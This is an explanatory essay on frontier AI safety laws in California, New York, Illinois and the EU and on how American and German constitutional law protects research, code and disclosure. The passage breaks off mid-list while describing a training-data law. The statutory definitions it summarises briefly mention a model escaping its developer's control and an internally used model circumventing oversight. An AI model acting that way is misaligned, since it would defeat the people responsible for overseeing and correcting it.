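# Government mandates on frontier AI labs: where safety procedure ends and interference with research begins

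## The safety laws for frontier AI developers and the line they draw

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the gravest harms such models might cause, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. These laws mostly require documentation. A company must write down how it looks for such dangers and what it does when it finds them, follow that document, and tell a government office when something goes badly wrong.

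A law of this sort requires a laboratory to write down a risk procedure and follow it, but leaves the company in charge of its research. A law that dictated which models to build, for example small medical models and no more autonomous agents, would put the legislature in charge instead. No legislature has passed such a law. The two kinds of law are easy to tell apart, but a legislature can move from the first to the second in small steps, none of which obviously changes the law's character. It can require a risk test, then specify which test, then set the score a model must reach before work may continue.

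Laws can range from procedural mandates to interference with research. A *procedural mandate* is a legal duty to plan, record, report or submit to a check, which leaves the content of the work to the developer. *Interference with research* is a legal duty or threat that decides what people study, how they study it, which results they may reach, or what they may publish. Four questions help to place a law between the two: whether it chooses the subject, the method, the acceptable finding, or what the company publishes. A "yes" to any of them means that the legislature has taken that decision over from the researchers. It does not make the law unlawful or even unwise, and no court uses these questions as a test. Governments have chosen both the method and the passing result for car crash tests for decades.

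### What the four laws require

The three American laws define most of their terms in nearly the same words. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. *Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or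 user.

The EU law applies according to the model and has no revenue test. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk because it includes harm to fundamental rights and to society at large.

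Summaries of these laws differ on dates and thresholds, partly because New York rewrote its act before it took effect. The table follows the legal texts where they settle the point. For California, the text is AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the act. For New York, it is the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and for Illinois, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The EU column takes its duties from the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* and its fines from the Commission's *Article 101*.

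| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Developers above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500m revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates |
| **Documents** | Public safety framework (large developers); transparency report with each new model | Same, plus an ownership and contact statement every two years | Same, plus an ownership and contact statement every year | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content, risk assessment and mitigation |
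| **Reports to government** | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; summaries of internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months (large developers) | Same, but 72 hours in place of 15 days | Same as New York | Notice that a model qualifies; serious incidents |
| **Outside audit** | None | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 (large developers) | None on a schedule, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
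| **Highest penalty** | $1m per violation | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 contains no general start date, but the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives it as 1 January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The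 New York State Senate's official listing, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date for the whole article.

Illinois's law, SB 315, phases in its duties in an awkward order. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The duty to publish transparency reports begins when the act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later. Throughout 2027, a large developer in Illinois must therefore summarise the risk assessments it made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This may matter little in practice, because California already requires the framework and New York will.

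In Europe, the duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines, including for refusing access. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other adequate means, and the Commission considers commitments under the code when setting the size of a fine.

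The penalties apply to fewer developers than the coverage row suggests. In all three states, frontier developers below the revenue line must publish basic transparency reports and report critical incidents, but the clauses that set the million-dollar penalties name only large developers. Those clauses also include an unusual violation. A large developer breaks the law if it "fails to comply with its own" framework, so the company writes much of the rule that the state attorney general can sue it for breaking. The Illinois General Assembly also made failure to commission the audit a violation.

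New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the agency's costs. The penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The requirement resembles a licence, but neither act gives the agency any stated ground for refusing a statement. Both acts let the agency decide what else the form must contain. New York's also authorises a new office in its Department of Financial Services to consider extra reporting and publication requirements, so the law's procedural requirements could grow without another vote in the legislature.

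### Why legislators chose to regulate management

The regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described this type of law in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which sorts rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which government intervenes. A technology-based rule applies when the firm acts and prescribes the equipment or technique, such as a particular chimney filter. A performance-based rule sets the result, such as a limit on chimney emissions, and lets the firm choose the technique. Management-based regulation applies earlier than either, at the planning stage. It requires the firm to study its own operations, identify the hazards, write down controls and keep checking that they work. Food safety was one of their main examples. Under the hazard analysis and critical control points system, a seafood or meat processor identifies the places on its production line where contamination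 could enter, sets limits for each and monitors them.

They also explain when a government would want such a rule. If firms in an industry are much alike, officials can find one good technique and prescribe it to all of them. If officials can measure the harm cheaply, they can set a limit and let firms decide how to meet it. Management-based regulation is useful when firms differ and the harm is expensive to measure, because each firm then knows far more about its own hazards than any inspector does.

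Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, because regulators cannot measure a catastrophe that has not happened, and tests for dangerous capabilities are imperfect substitutes. It meets the first condition less clearly. The few frontier laboratories train broadly similar systems, so in principle an official could prescribe a common technique. But techniques change too quickly for this to work, and one that a legislature wrote into law in 2025 might be obsolete before the first enforcement action.

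The California legislature's findings, in AGORA's copy of the act, support the same conclusion. They describe the frontier as "rapidly evolving", mention drawing on industry expertise, and note that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. They also say that reporting was inconsistent, with some developers disclosing too little for the public to rely on. SB 53 therefore made an existing industry practice mandatory. The drafters also expected their thresholds to become outdated. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, and the EU Act makes the Commission responsible for amending its computing threshold as the technology changes.

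For SB 53's framework duty, the answers to the four questions are mostly reassuring to a research laboratory. On subject, the answer is "partly", because the state picks some topics that the company has to think about but removes none from its agenda. The act lists ten matters that a framework must cover, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. On method, the answer is "no", since the thresholds for dangerous capability are those the developer itself uses. On findings, the answer is also "no". Nothing in SB 53 forbids a company to conclude that its model poses a catastrophic risk, publish a summary of that conclusion and release the model anyway, provided its own framework permits this. Only the last question gets a clear "yes", because the company must publish the framework, along with summaries of its risk assessments and their results, although it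 may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security.

That third answer is also the standard complaint against management-based regulation. A company can write an undemanding plan and follow it exactly. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that describes a weak plan as a strong one takes some legal risk, but the act sets no minimum level of safety. Coglianese and Lazer recognised in other industries that firms may treat planning as a formality, and that an agency needs enough expertise to tell a good plan from a bad one if it wants to prevent this. An agency with that expertise will probably want to use it by specifying what an adequate plan contains and how a competent firm tests. Each such specification makes the law more effective but also brings it closer to choosing the method. This is the main reason to doubt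 that a procedural mandate will stay procedural if left alone.

### Regulating the company or the model

A second design choice is what triggers the law. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should apply to companies rather than individual models. Part of their argument is that the amount of computing used in training is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do, because developers can also improve a model by giving it more time to reason when it answers, or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. A threshold based on training compute alone will therefore become a less reliable measure of danger.

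The other part is that much of what could go wrong at a frontier laboratory depends on the organisation as a whole, including how it secures its research secrets, what it lets unreleased models do inside the company, and whether anyone senior has the authority to stop a project. A rule that applies to one finished model at a time misses most of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore proposed a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. The resulting duties would cover the company's conduct generally, somewhat as bank supervision covers a whole bank rather than each loan. Smaller firms would be exempt, whatever models they trained.

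The main objection to a spending threshold is that if techniques spread and costs fall, a small company could build a model with hazardous capabilities while spending far less than the threshold, and a law limited to large companies would not cover it. The California legislature conceded in its findings that smaller developers' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. The best reply is that dangerous capabilities will most likely appear first at the companies that spend the most, so supervising those companies gives governments some warning and some experience before the capabilities spread. That reply depends on the leaders staying ahead long enough for governments to act on what they learn.

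The three state laws combine a computing threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for the company. Revenue is a cruder measure than spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell escapes the fuller duties under a revenue test, but not under a spending test. Regulating the company has mixed effects on interference with research. Officials need not judge any particular model, which keeps them at some distance from the science, but a duty that covers everything a company does also covers research that never leads to a product.

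### Constitutional review and federal pre-emption

In the United States, a developer that objected to one of these laws would probably turn first to the First Amendment, because a duty to publish is *compelled speech*, speech that the law forces a person or company to make. A court would apply one of three tests, depending on the kind of speech rule. *Strict scrutiny* is the hardest for the government to pass. It must show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to serve it, and it usually loses, as a town would if it allowed lawn signs about football but banned lawn signs about war. *Intermediate scrutiny* covers, among other things, most restrictions on *commercial speech*, speech tied to a business transaction, such as a limit on billboards for casinos. The government must show a substantial interest and a rule that directly advances it without restricting much more speech than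 necessary. *Zauderer review*, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's newspaper advertisements, is the easiest to pass. It applies when a business must disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, such as the calorie counts on a chain restaurant's menu. A court will uphold the rule if it reasonably relates to a legitimate government interest and does not unduly burden the business. A model's release date seems much like a calorie count, but a company's opinion of the chance that its model will help to kill 50 people does not, and that kind of difference has been decisive in litigation over other disclosure laws.

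As of early December 2026, no federal statute pre-empts (overrides) the three state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts so far: an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but on 19 November its co-sponsor Lori Trahan proposed rewriting it so that more protective state laws would survive.

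## What the law protects when it protects research

A frontier developer that claims a safety law interferes with its research must first identify a right that the law infringes. The US Constitution does not mention research, but American judges have partly protected it under the First Amendment, mostly in disputes about universities. Germany's constitution and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly protect the freedom of scientific research, but both allow legislatures to limit it for good enough reasons. Neither tradition developed around companies that do research to sell the results, so an AI laboratory has to argue partly by analogy in both.

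### Academic freedom in the United States

In 1954 the attorney general of New Hampshire, looking for "subversive" people on behalf of the state legislature, summoned the Marxist economist Paul Sweezy. Sweezy answered most questions and denied ever having been a Communist or having taught the violent overthrow of the government. But he would not discuss a guest lecture he had given at the University of New Hampshire, or his own and other people's activities in the Progressive Party. A state court held him in contempt and ordered him to jail, but the US Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957).

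Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, which lawyers now cite more than the main one. He wrote that government must leave scholarly inquiry alone except for reasons that are "exigent and obviously compelling" (FindLaw). He also took from a statement by South African universities a list of four "essential freedoms" that let a university decide on academic grounds who teaches, what they teach, how they teach it and which students to admit (MR Online).

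A commercial laboratory would struggle to rely on Frankfurter's opinion. Only one other justice joined it, so it binds no court, and its argument rests on what free universities do for a free society. The MR Online item also relays a warning that "universities-as-corporations" could use the four freedoms to present managerial autonomy as academic freedom. That warning applies more strongly to a commercial laboratory.

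Companies do have speech rights, however. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacies' prescribing records, reasoning that creating and disseminating information is speech. By that reasoning, a laboratory's research papers would have substantial protection whatever its legal form, but it is harder to say how far the law protects its work other than publishing.

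The Supreme Court considered an institution's internal papers in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). In 1985 the university had denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor at its Wharton business school. She complained of discrimination by race, sex and national origin to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates job discrimination. She said that the department chairman had sexually harassed her and, after she insisted on a professional relationship, sent the tenure committee a negative letter. Most of her department had recommended her. Nobody gave her a reason for the denial, but she discovered that the committee had justified it by saying that Wharton was not interested in research on China, which she called a pretext.

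The EEOC issued a subpoena for Tung's tenure file and those of five men she said the university had treated better. The university withheld the outside reviewers' letters, the chairman's letter and the records of the committees' deliberations. It wanted the courts to make the agency prove a specific need for such papers, not just their relevance. Its constitutional argument was that reviewers write frankly only if their letters stay confidential. Without frank letters, it argued, a committee cannot tell good scholars from weak ones, so weaker scholars get tenure, teaching and scholarship decline, and the university loses part of its control over who may teach.

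All nine justices rejected the argument. In the Court's opinion (FindLaw), Justice Harry Blackmun distinguished this subpoena from the measures in the older academic freedom cases. In those cases, government had tried to control what people at universities said, or had replaced a university's criteria for choosing teachers with its own, as when New York made its teachers certify whether they had belonged to the Communist Party. The EEOC's subpoena did not steer the university towards or away from any subject or point of view, and the university could still use any hiring criteria except the discriminatory ones that Congress had banned.

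Blackmun also thought the harm was too remote. Taxes leave a university with less money to compete for professors, but no one thinks they therefore violate academic freedom. The harm was not certain to occur, either. Some reviewers might become more guarded, but others might support their judgements with specific examples, which would improve the reviews.

A frontier developer could easily make the university's argument that if state officials can read its risk assessments, its researchers will write blander ones and its safety decisions will get worse. That may well be true, and it is a serious policy objection, but as a constitutional objection it would probably fail for the reasons Blackmun gave. When he rejected the university's separate claim to a common-law privilege, he also asked where such claims would end, since writers, publishers, musicians and lawyers could all bring them.

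The case is less useful to governments for two reasons. First, until a proceeding began, federal law made it a crime for EEOC officials to publish the material they had obtained. The ruling therefore supports confidential reporting better than forced publication, which American courts judge by separate tests. Second, Blackmun noted that the First Amendment problems would be obvious if government tried to direct the content of speech at a private university.

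Blackmun's opinion is also in some tension with Frankfurter's view that it hardly matters whether government intervenes openly or merely acts in a way that makes scholars timid. Blackmun's Court wanted a much closer connection between the government's act and the harm. If a developer quoted Frankfurter against a state mandate, the state would quote Blackmun, who is the better authority.

### Regulating conduct and regulating speech

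*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), a case about military recruiting, shows how the Court would probably treat a duty to run safety tests. Many law schools restricted military recruiters because they objected to the armed forces' policy on gay service members. Congress responded with the Solomon Amendment, which withdrew certain federal funds from any university that gave military recruiters less access to students than it gave other employers. An association of law schools and faculties, the Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights (FAIR), sued, and all eight justices who took part upheld the statute.

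In the opinion, as published by FindLaw, Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the law governed what the schools must do and left them free to say what they liked. They could still put up signs against the military's policy or help students organise protests. The schools pointed out that they had to send emails for the Army, such as ones telling students where to meet the recruiter. Roberts accepted that the First Amendment applies even to compelled statements of fact. But he held that the emails were incidental to a rule about conduct, and that a school had to send them only if it did so for other employers. He contrasted this with *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), in which a state had forced schoolchildren to salute the flag and recite a pledge.

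Much of what happens in an AI laboratory is conduct in this sense, including training a model, guarding its weights, and attacking it to see whether it will help design a pathogen. The Supreme Court has never squarely held that the First Amendment protects doing an experiment, as distinct from writing about it. If a law orders a developer to run a particular test and file a form confirming that it did, the form is about as incidental to the conduct as the recruiter's email.

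Under this reasoning, a statute that leaves researchers free to choose their methods may be easier to challenge as a speech rule than one that prescribes them. California's SB 53, now in force, prescribes no test, and its central requirement for large developers is a public document. A judge would find it hard to call that document incidental to a rule about conduct, because it is most of what the act requires. Developers also can't avoid the requirement by staying silent, as the law schools could by sending no emails for anyone.

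### Code, weights and outputs

Software is hard to place on either side of this divide because a program is both a text that programmers read and a device that does things. The courts first confronted the problem in the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption with weapons and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the case that followed. A federal district court in California ruled in 1996 that the code was speech. An appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein in 1999 but did not extend the protection to object code, the translated version that only a machine uses. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, so that opinion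 is not binding.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A third appeals court took much the same approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) and upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Source code therefore has some protection, but the government can often regulate a program because of what it does.

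Financial software is a closer comparison to AI because its makers sell outputs that customers act on. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and advertised that they should follow its signals without exercising judgement. The company argued that having to register with the regulator restricted its speech. The court disagreed because customers were meant to obey the signals mechanically. A year earlier, in *Taucher v. Born*, a district court in Washington had ruled the other way for publishers whose newsletters, books and programs gave general trading advice to anyone who bought them. The more a person thinks about an output before acting on it, the more it resembles speech. A chatbot's essay on monetary policy would be protected, but commands that an AI agent sends to other software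 probably would not be.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Mark and Scher compare them with object code. Weights instruct a machine, and nobody writes them one by one or discusses them as ideas. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024) reaches the same conclusion, noting that leading specialists needed months and large amounts of computing even to begin to interpret a medium-sized model. This argument depends partly on the state of interpretability research. It would be much weaker if people could one day read weights as easily as code, although it would still be true that no human had written them.

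Whether the law protects AI outputs is more contested. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made the best-known case against protection in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that constitutional speech needs a speaker who has rights and means to communicate something. The model has no such rights, the developer does not know what the model will write, and the user who asks a question is not the source of the answer. The Lawfare article gives the example of ChatGPT, which can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm although OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about it. ChatGPT can also rank Paul as the best Beatle when neither the user nor anyone at OpenAI agrees. On this view, an AI system is a tool for expression, and tools get weaker protection than speech itself. Even this weaker protection, according to the article,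 would defeat a law that forbade AI systems to criticise the government.

Those who favour protection reply that a developer makes expressive choices when it selects training material, rewards some answers over others, writes instructions about tone and values, and decides what the model should refuse to discuss. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection and ordering of other people's posts as the company's own expression, and shaping a model's answers is arguably similar. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that opinion but asked whether a human has made an expressive choice at all when a company leaves the decision to an AI system. The argument for protection seems strong for a model's political tone or its refusals, which developers deliberate over, and weak for its answer to an obscure chemistry question. In an early ruling against developers,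 a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025, at a preliminary stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to hold that a chatbot's words were speech.

Mark and Scher take a middle position. They expect courts to protect training and inference algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss much as academics do, but not weights. They expect outputs to be protected as the user's amplified speech, even if the model sometimes distorts what the user meant, but the model itself would have no speech rights. They disagree with Salib about whether outputs are the user's speech, and both positions are guesses about how courts would rule on a question they had barely addressed. Mark and Scher also think that academic AI research clearly has First Amendment protection and that commercial research probably does too, perhaps in a weaker form.

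Mark and Scher also stress that protection does not prevent regulation. Courts have allowed prosecutors to charge an engineer with illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, and have upheld limits on files for making untraceable guns, because the government was concerned with what the software did. On that reasoning, a law aimed at a model's dangerous abilities would face intermediate scrutiny, which it could well survive. But today's safety tests mostly examine text, and a court might decide that a rule about which text a model may produce regulates speech by its content, which would trigger strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think a narrow rule against, say, instructions for biological weapons could pass even that. They expect licensing of model releases to survive more easily than classification of research findings.

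This analysis deserves some caution. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development, and the paper is written to help legislators restrict it. The institute's page for the project, Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the analysis as a starting point in a field outside its team's expertise. Still, the paper's main distinction follows from the older software cases. A frontier laboratory's First Amendment claims are strongest for papers and readable code, and weakest for weights and training runs, which most safety laws address.

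### The freedom of science in Europe

Article 13 of the EU Charter provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and, in a separate sentence, that academic freedom "shall be respected". The first sentence does not mention universities, so a company can argue from the wording that it is protected too, an argument it does not have in America. The Charter binds the EU's own institutions, including when they legislate, and member states when they apply EU law. A developer could therefore invoke Article 13 against the AI Act or against a decision by the Commission. Under Article 52, any limit on the right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be proportionate to a recognised public aim or the rights of others.

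The Court of Justice applied Article 13 in *Commission v Hungary* (2020), a case about the Central European University in Budapest. Hungary had allowed foreign universities to operate only if they also taught in their home country and their home government had a treaty with Hungary. The court held that these conditions infringed academic freedom, the freedom to found universities and the freedom to conduct a business. Because the conditions threatened a whole university's ability to operate, the case is a poor guide to how the court would treat paperwork duties. But it shows that Article 13 can protect an institution as well as an individual scholar. A commercial laboratory could also invoke the freedom to conduct a business under Article 16, although EU courts have generally let legislatures restrict it widely.

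Germany has the more developed case law. Article 5(3) of its constitution, the Basic Law, declares that science, research and teaching are free. Susanne Baer, then a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, summarised the principle in 2019 by saying that decisions that are scientific at their core belong to science, so the researcher, ahead of the state or administrators, steers the research. She added that this plainly did not sufficiently describe reality, and asked whether money or algorithms now steer it. In a frontier laboratory, commercial pressure may determine more of the research agenda than any statute does, but constitutional rights of this kind mainly restrain the state.

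The court applied the principle to a hazardous technology in 2010, when the state of Saxony-Anhalt challenged parts of the federal Genetic Engineering Act. The full judgment by the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) covers three kinds of duty that closely resemble proposals for AI:

- **Registration.** Anyone releasing a genetically modified organism in a permitted experiment had to notify a federal office at least three working days before. Farmers growing an approved modified crop had to do so three months before sowing. The office put the organism, its modified traits and the site on the internet. Saxony-Anhalt argued that this would lead vandals to the fields.
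- **Care.** People handling approved organisms had to take precautions against substantial harm to health, the environment and neighbouring farms, and to follow good professional practice.
- **Liability.** If modified material spread to a neighbour's land and substantially interfered with its use, the neighbour could claim compensation without proving fault. For organisms that had no approval for sale, as in many experiments, traces at the limit of detection could be enough.

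The court found that each of these limited the freedom of research. Registration did so only slightly, by adding a deadline and a form to the conditions for running a project. The care duties went further, because they affected a researcher's freedom to choose questions and methods and to carry out the work. The court reasoned that liability can direct research without an order to any researcher, because the risk of having to pay a neighbour, and the cost of avoiding it, can determine which question a scientist asks, how large the experiment is and where it takes place. The American justices had found this kind of indirect effect too remote in the tenure case.

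The court nevertheless upheld all three duties. The German constitution protects human life and health, neighbours' property and livelihoods, and the natural environment, so the legislature could weigh them against the freedom of research. The judges accepted that research serves society best when researchers don't have to prove its usefulness or fit it to a political purpose. But they observed that research on an organism before its approval can be especially dangerous, because nobody yet knows how the organism behaves. A government could make the same argument about an AI model that is partway through training.

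Scientific uncertainty also strengthened the legislature's position. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010) explains that the legislature had a special duty of care, and wide discretion over how to meet it, because releases might be impossible to reverse and science had not settled their long-term effects. It also treats public transparency as a legitimate aim in its own right. If a German court applied this reasoning about uncertainty to frontier AI, the usual objection that the risks are speculative would help a developer little.

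The court stressed that the care duties did not demand absolutely certain precautions, which could have amounted to a ban on organisms that the law permitted. Officials could require only what was necessary and reasonable in each case. The freedom of research covers experimental work at universities "in any event", but the court would not test a rule against that freedom if the rule applied only to commercial use. A company affected by such a rule would have to rely on its rights to pursue an occupation and to own property. The AI Act's duties for model providers apply when a model is placed on the market, so a government could argue that they are commercial rules and raise no issue of research freedom. A developer would answer that the same duties also affect how it trains and tests the model.

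German and American courts do most of their analysis at different stages. An American developer may lose at the outset, because the court finds no protected speech or only an incidental burden on speech. A German developer would more easily show that a duty limits its research, but would probably lose when the court weighed the reasons for the duty.

### Where the four questions come from

The four questions for judging where a law falls between safety procedure and interference with research draw on both of these bodies of law. The questions about subject and method come from two of Frankfurter's freedoms, a university's freedom to decide what it teaches and how. The German court's account of research as the free choice of questions, methods and conduct also supports these two questions. Frankfurter's other two freedoms, to choose staff and students, have no counterpart in the frontier safety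 laws. The questions about findings and publication come mainly from American speech cases.

The choice of **subject** has the broadest support. Frankfurter and the German court both named it, and Blackmun upheld the EEOC's subpoena partly because it did not push the university towards or away from particular subjects. An American law that restricted which topics a laboratory's researchers could write about would almost certainly face strict scrutiny. Protection is much less certain if the law forbids building a certain kind of model but lets everyone discuss it, because the state would argue that it was regulating conduct rather than speech. AI researchers often learn about a system by building it, so this distinction may leave their most important choices of subject unprotected.

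Publication has the strongest legal protection in the United States, because the First Amendment applies directly to both orders to speak and orders to keep silent. In Germany, a duty to publish basic facts about an experiment counted as a light burden that the public interest could justify.

There is good authority against one kind of law that dictates **the acceptable finding**, and little against another. The flag-salute case, *Barnette*, weighs against a law that would make researchers profess an official conclusion, such as that a model is safe when they believe it is dangerous. A law that halts a release when a model fails a test is different, because the researchers may still conclude and say whatever they like. Lawfare's article describes a hypothetical rule under which a model fails if testers can get it to design a new biological weapon. The developer may have to shelve the model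 for lack of a reliable safeguard. The article compares this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it prevents protesters from burning effigies. It would object only to something like a standard deliberately set impossibly high. A legislature can therefore probably choose what result counts as passing, although a scientist might reasonably consider that the most intrusive choice.

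A researcher's choice of **method** has the least legal support in America. The nearest authority is Frankfurter's freedom to decide how to teach, which comes from a non-binding opinion about universities. After *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, a required testing procedure looks like regulated conduct rather than protected speech, except perhaps where the law dictates the content of code that engineers write and share. German law treats the choice of method as part of the freedom of research, so a government there must justify restricting it, as it did successfully in the genetic engineering case.

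## Public disclosure: required facts and required judgments

American law protects publication more than any other part of a laboratory's work, and publication is also what California's SB 53 controls most directly. By early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether SB 53's disclosure duties are constitutional. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, had decided several challenges to other disclosure laws since 2024. It heard another, from an AI company, in November 2026. Broadly, under the decisions so far, a state can make a company publish facts about its own business, but rarely opinions on a contested question. A frontier developer's safety documents contain a good deal of both.

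### How a court tests a duty to publish

A judge first decides whether the law compels speech. A law that requires a company to post a document on its website does so almost by definition. The state can argue that the words are incidental to a rule about conduct, as they were in the emails law schools had to send for military recruiters, but that argument is weak when the document is the main thing the law requires.

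Next, the judge decides whether the speech is commercial, because a law that compels noncommercial speech normally faces strict scrutiny. The narrowest definition covers only speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts also consider whether the speech promotes a product or has an economic motive, and that they disagree about how far the category extends beyond advertising. A safety document doesn't propose a sale, so a state defending a law that requires one needs a broader definition that includes information that helps people decide whether to buy or invest.

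If the speech is commercial, the judge chooses between two easier tests. Intermediate scrutiny is known as *Central Hudson*, after the 1980 case that set it out. *Zauderer* review is more lenient, and judges disagree about when it applies.

Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of the *Zauderer* test. The lawyer in that case had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs, so the required disclosure corrected a misleading advertisement. Some judges, and many companies that challenge disclosure laws, infer that the test covers only rules against deception. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority view. Other courts have applied *Zauderer* to warnings about cigarettes and sugar, country-of-origin labels on meat, and a federal rule that made companies explain why they bought back their own shares. Still others treat *Zauderer*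 as an exception within intermediate scrutiny, as the court staff's summary of *NAWG v. Bonta* does. The choice of test matters because under *Central Hudson* the state may need evidence that the disclosure works and that a less burdensome one would not be enough.

Judges also disagree about what makes a fact "uncontroversial". In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because the notices concerned abortion. A year later the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule requiring phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Scientists disagreed about the danger, but the shops did not have to take sides in a heated political dispute.

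Later panels of the same court have been stricter. *NAWG v. Bonta* concerned glyphosate, a weedkiller that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed as a probable carcinogen. California law therefore required businesses to warn customers about cancer, although other regulators had found no such danger. The Ninth Circuit held that the scientific dispute made the warning controversial. By that reasoning, a state would probably lose if it made AI developers print a warning that their models might kill thousands of people, because experts disagree about that too. SB 53 doesn't require such a warning and lets developers choose their own words.

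Finally, the judge examines tailoring, or how closely the rule fits its purpose. Under strict scrutiny, the judge will usually strike down the law if any workable alternative would burden speech less. Intermediate scrutiny gives the state more leeway.

The two most recent cases, on training data and climate reporting, both reached the Ninth Circuit at a preliminary stage. In each, a company had asked a judge to block a law while the lawsuit continued, which required showing, among other things, that the company would probably win. A state that defeats such a request can still lose the case.

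### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first major test for an AI transparency law concerns AB 2013, a California statute of 2024 about training data. Unlike SB 53, it has no computing or revenue threshold and applies to developers of generative AI systems that Californians can publicly use. Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind its system. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces the twelve topics that a summary must address:

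- where the data came from or who owns them, how they serve the system's purpose, roughly how many data points there are, and of what types
- whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
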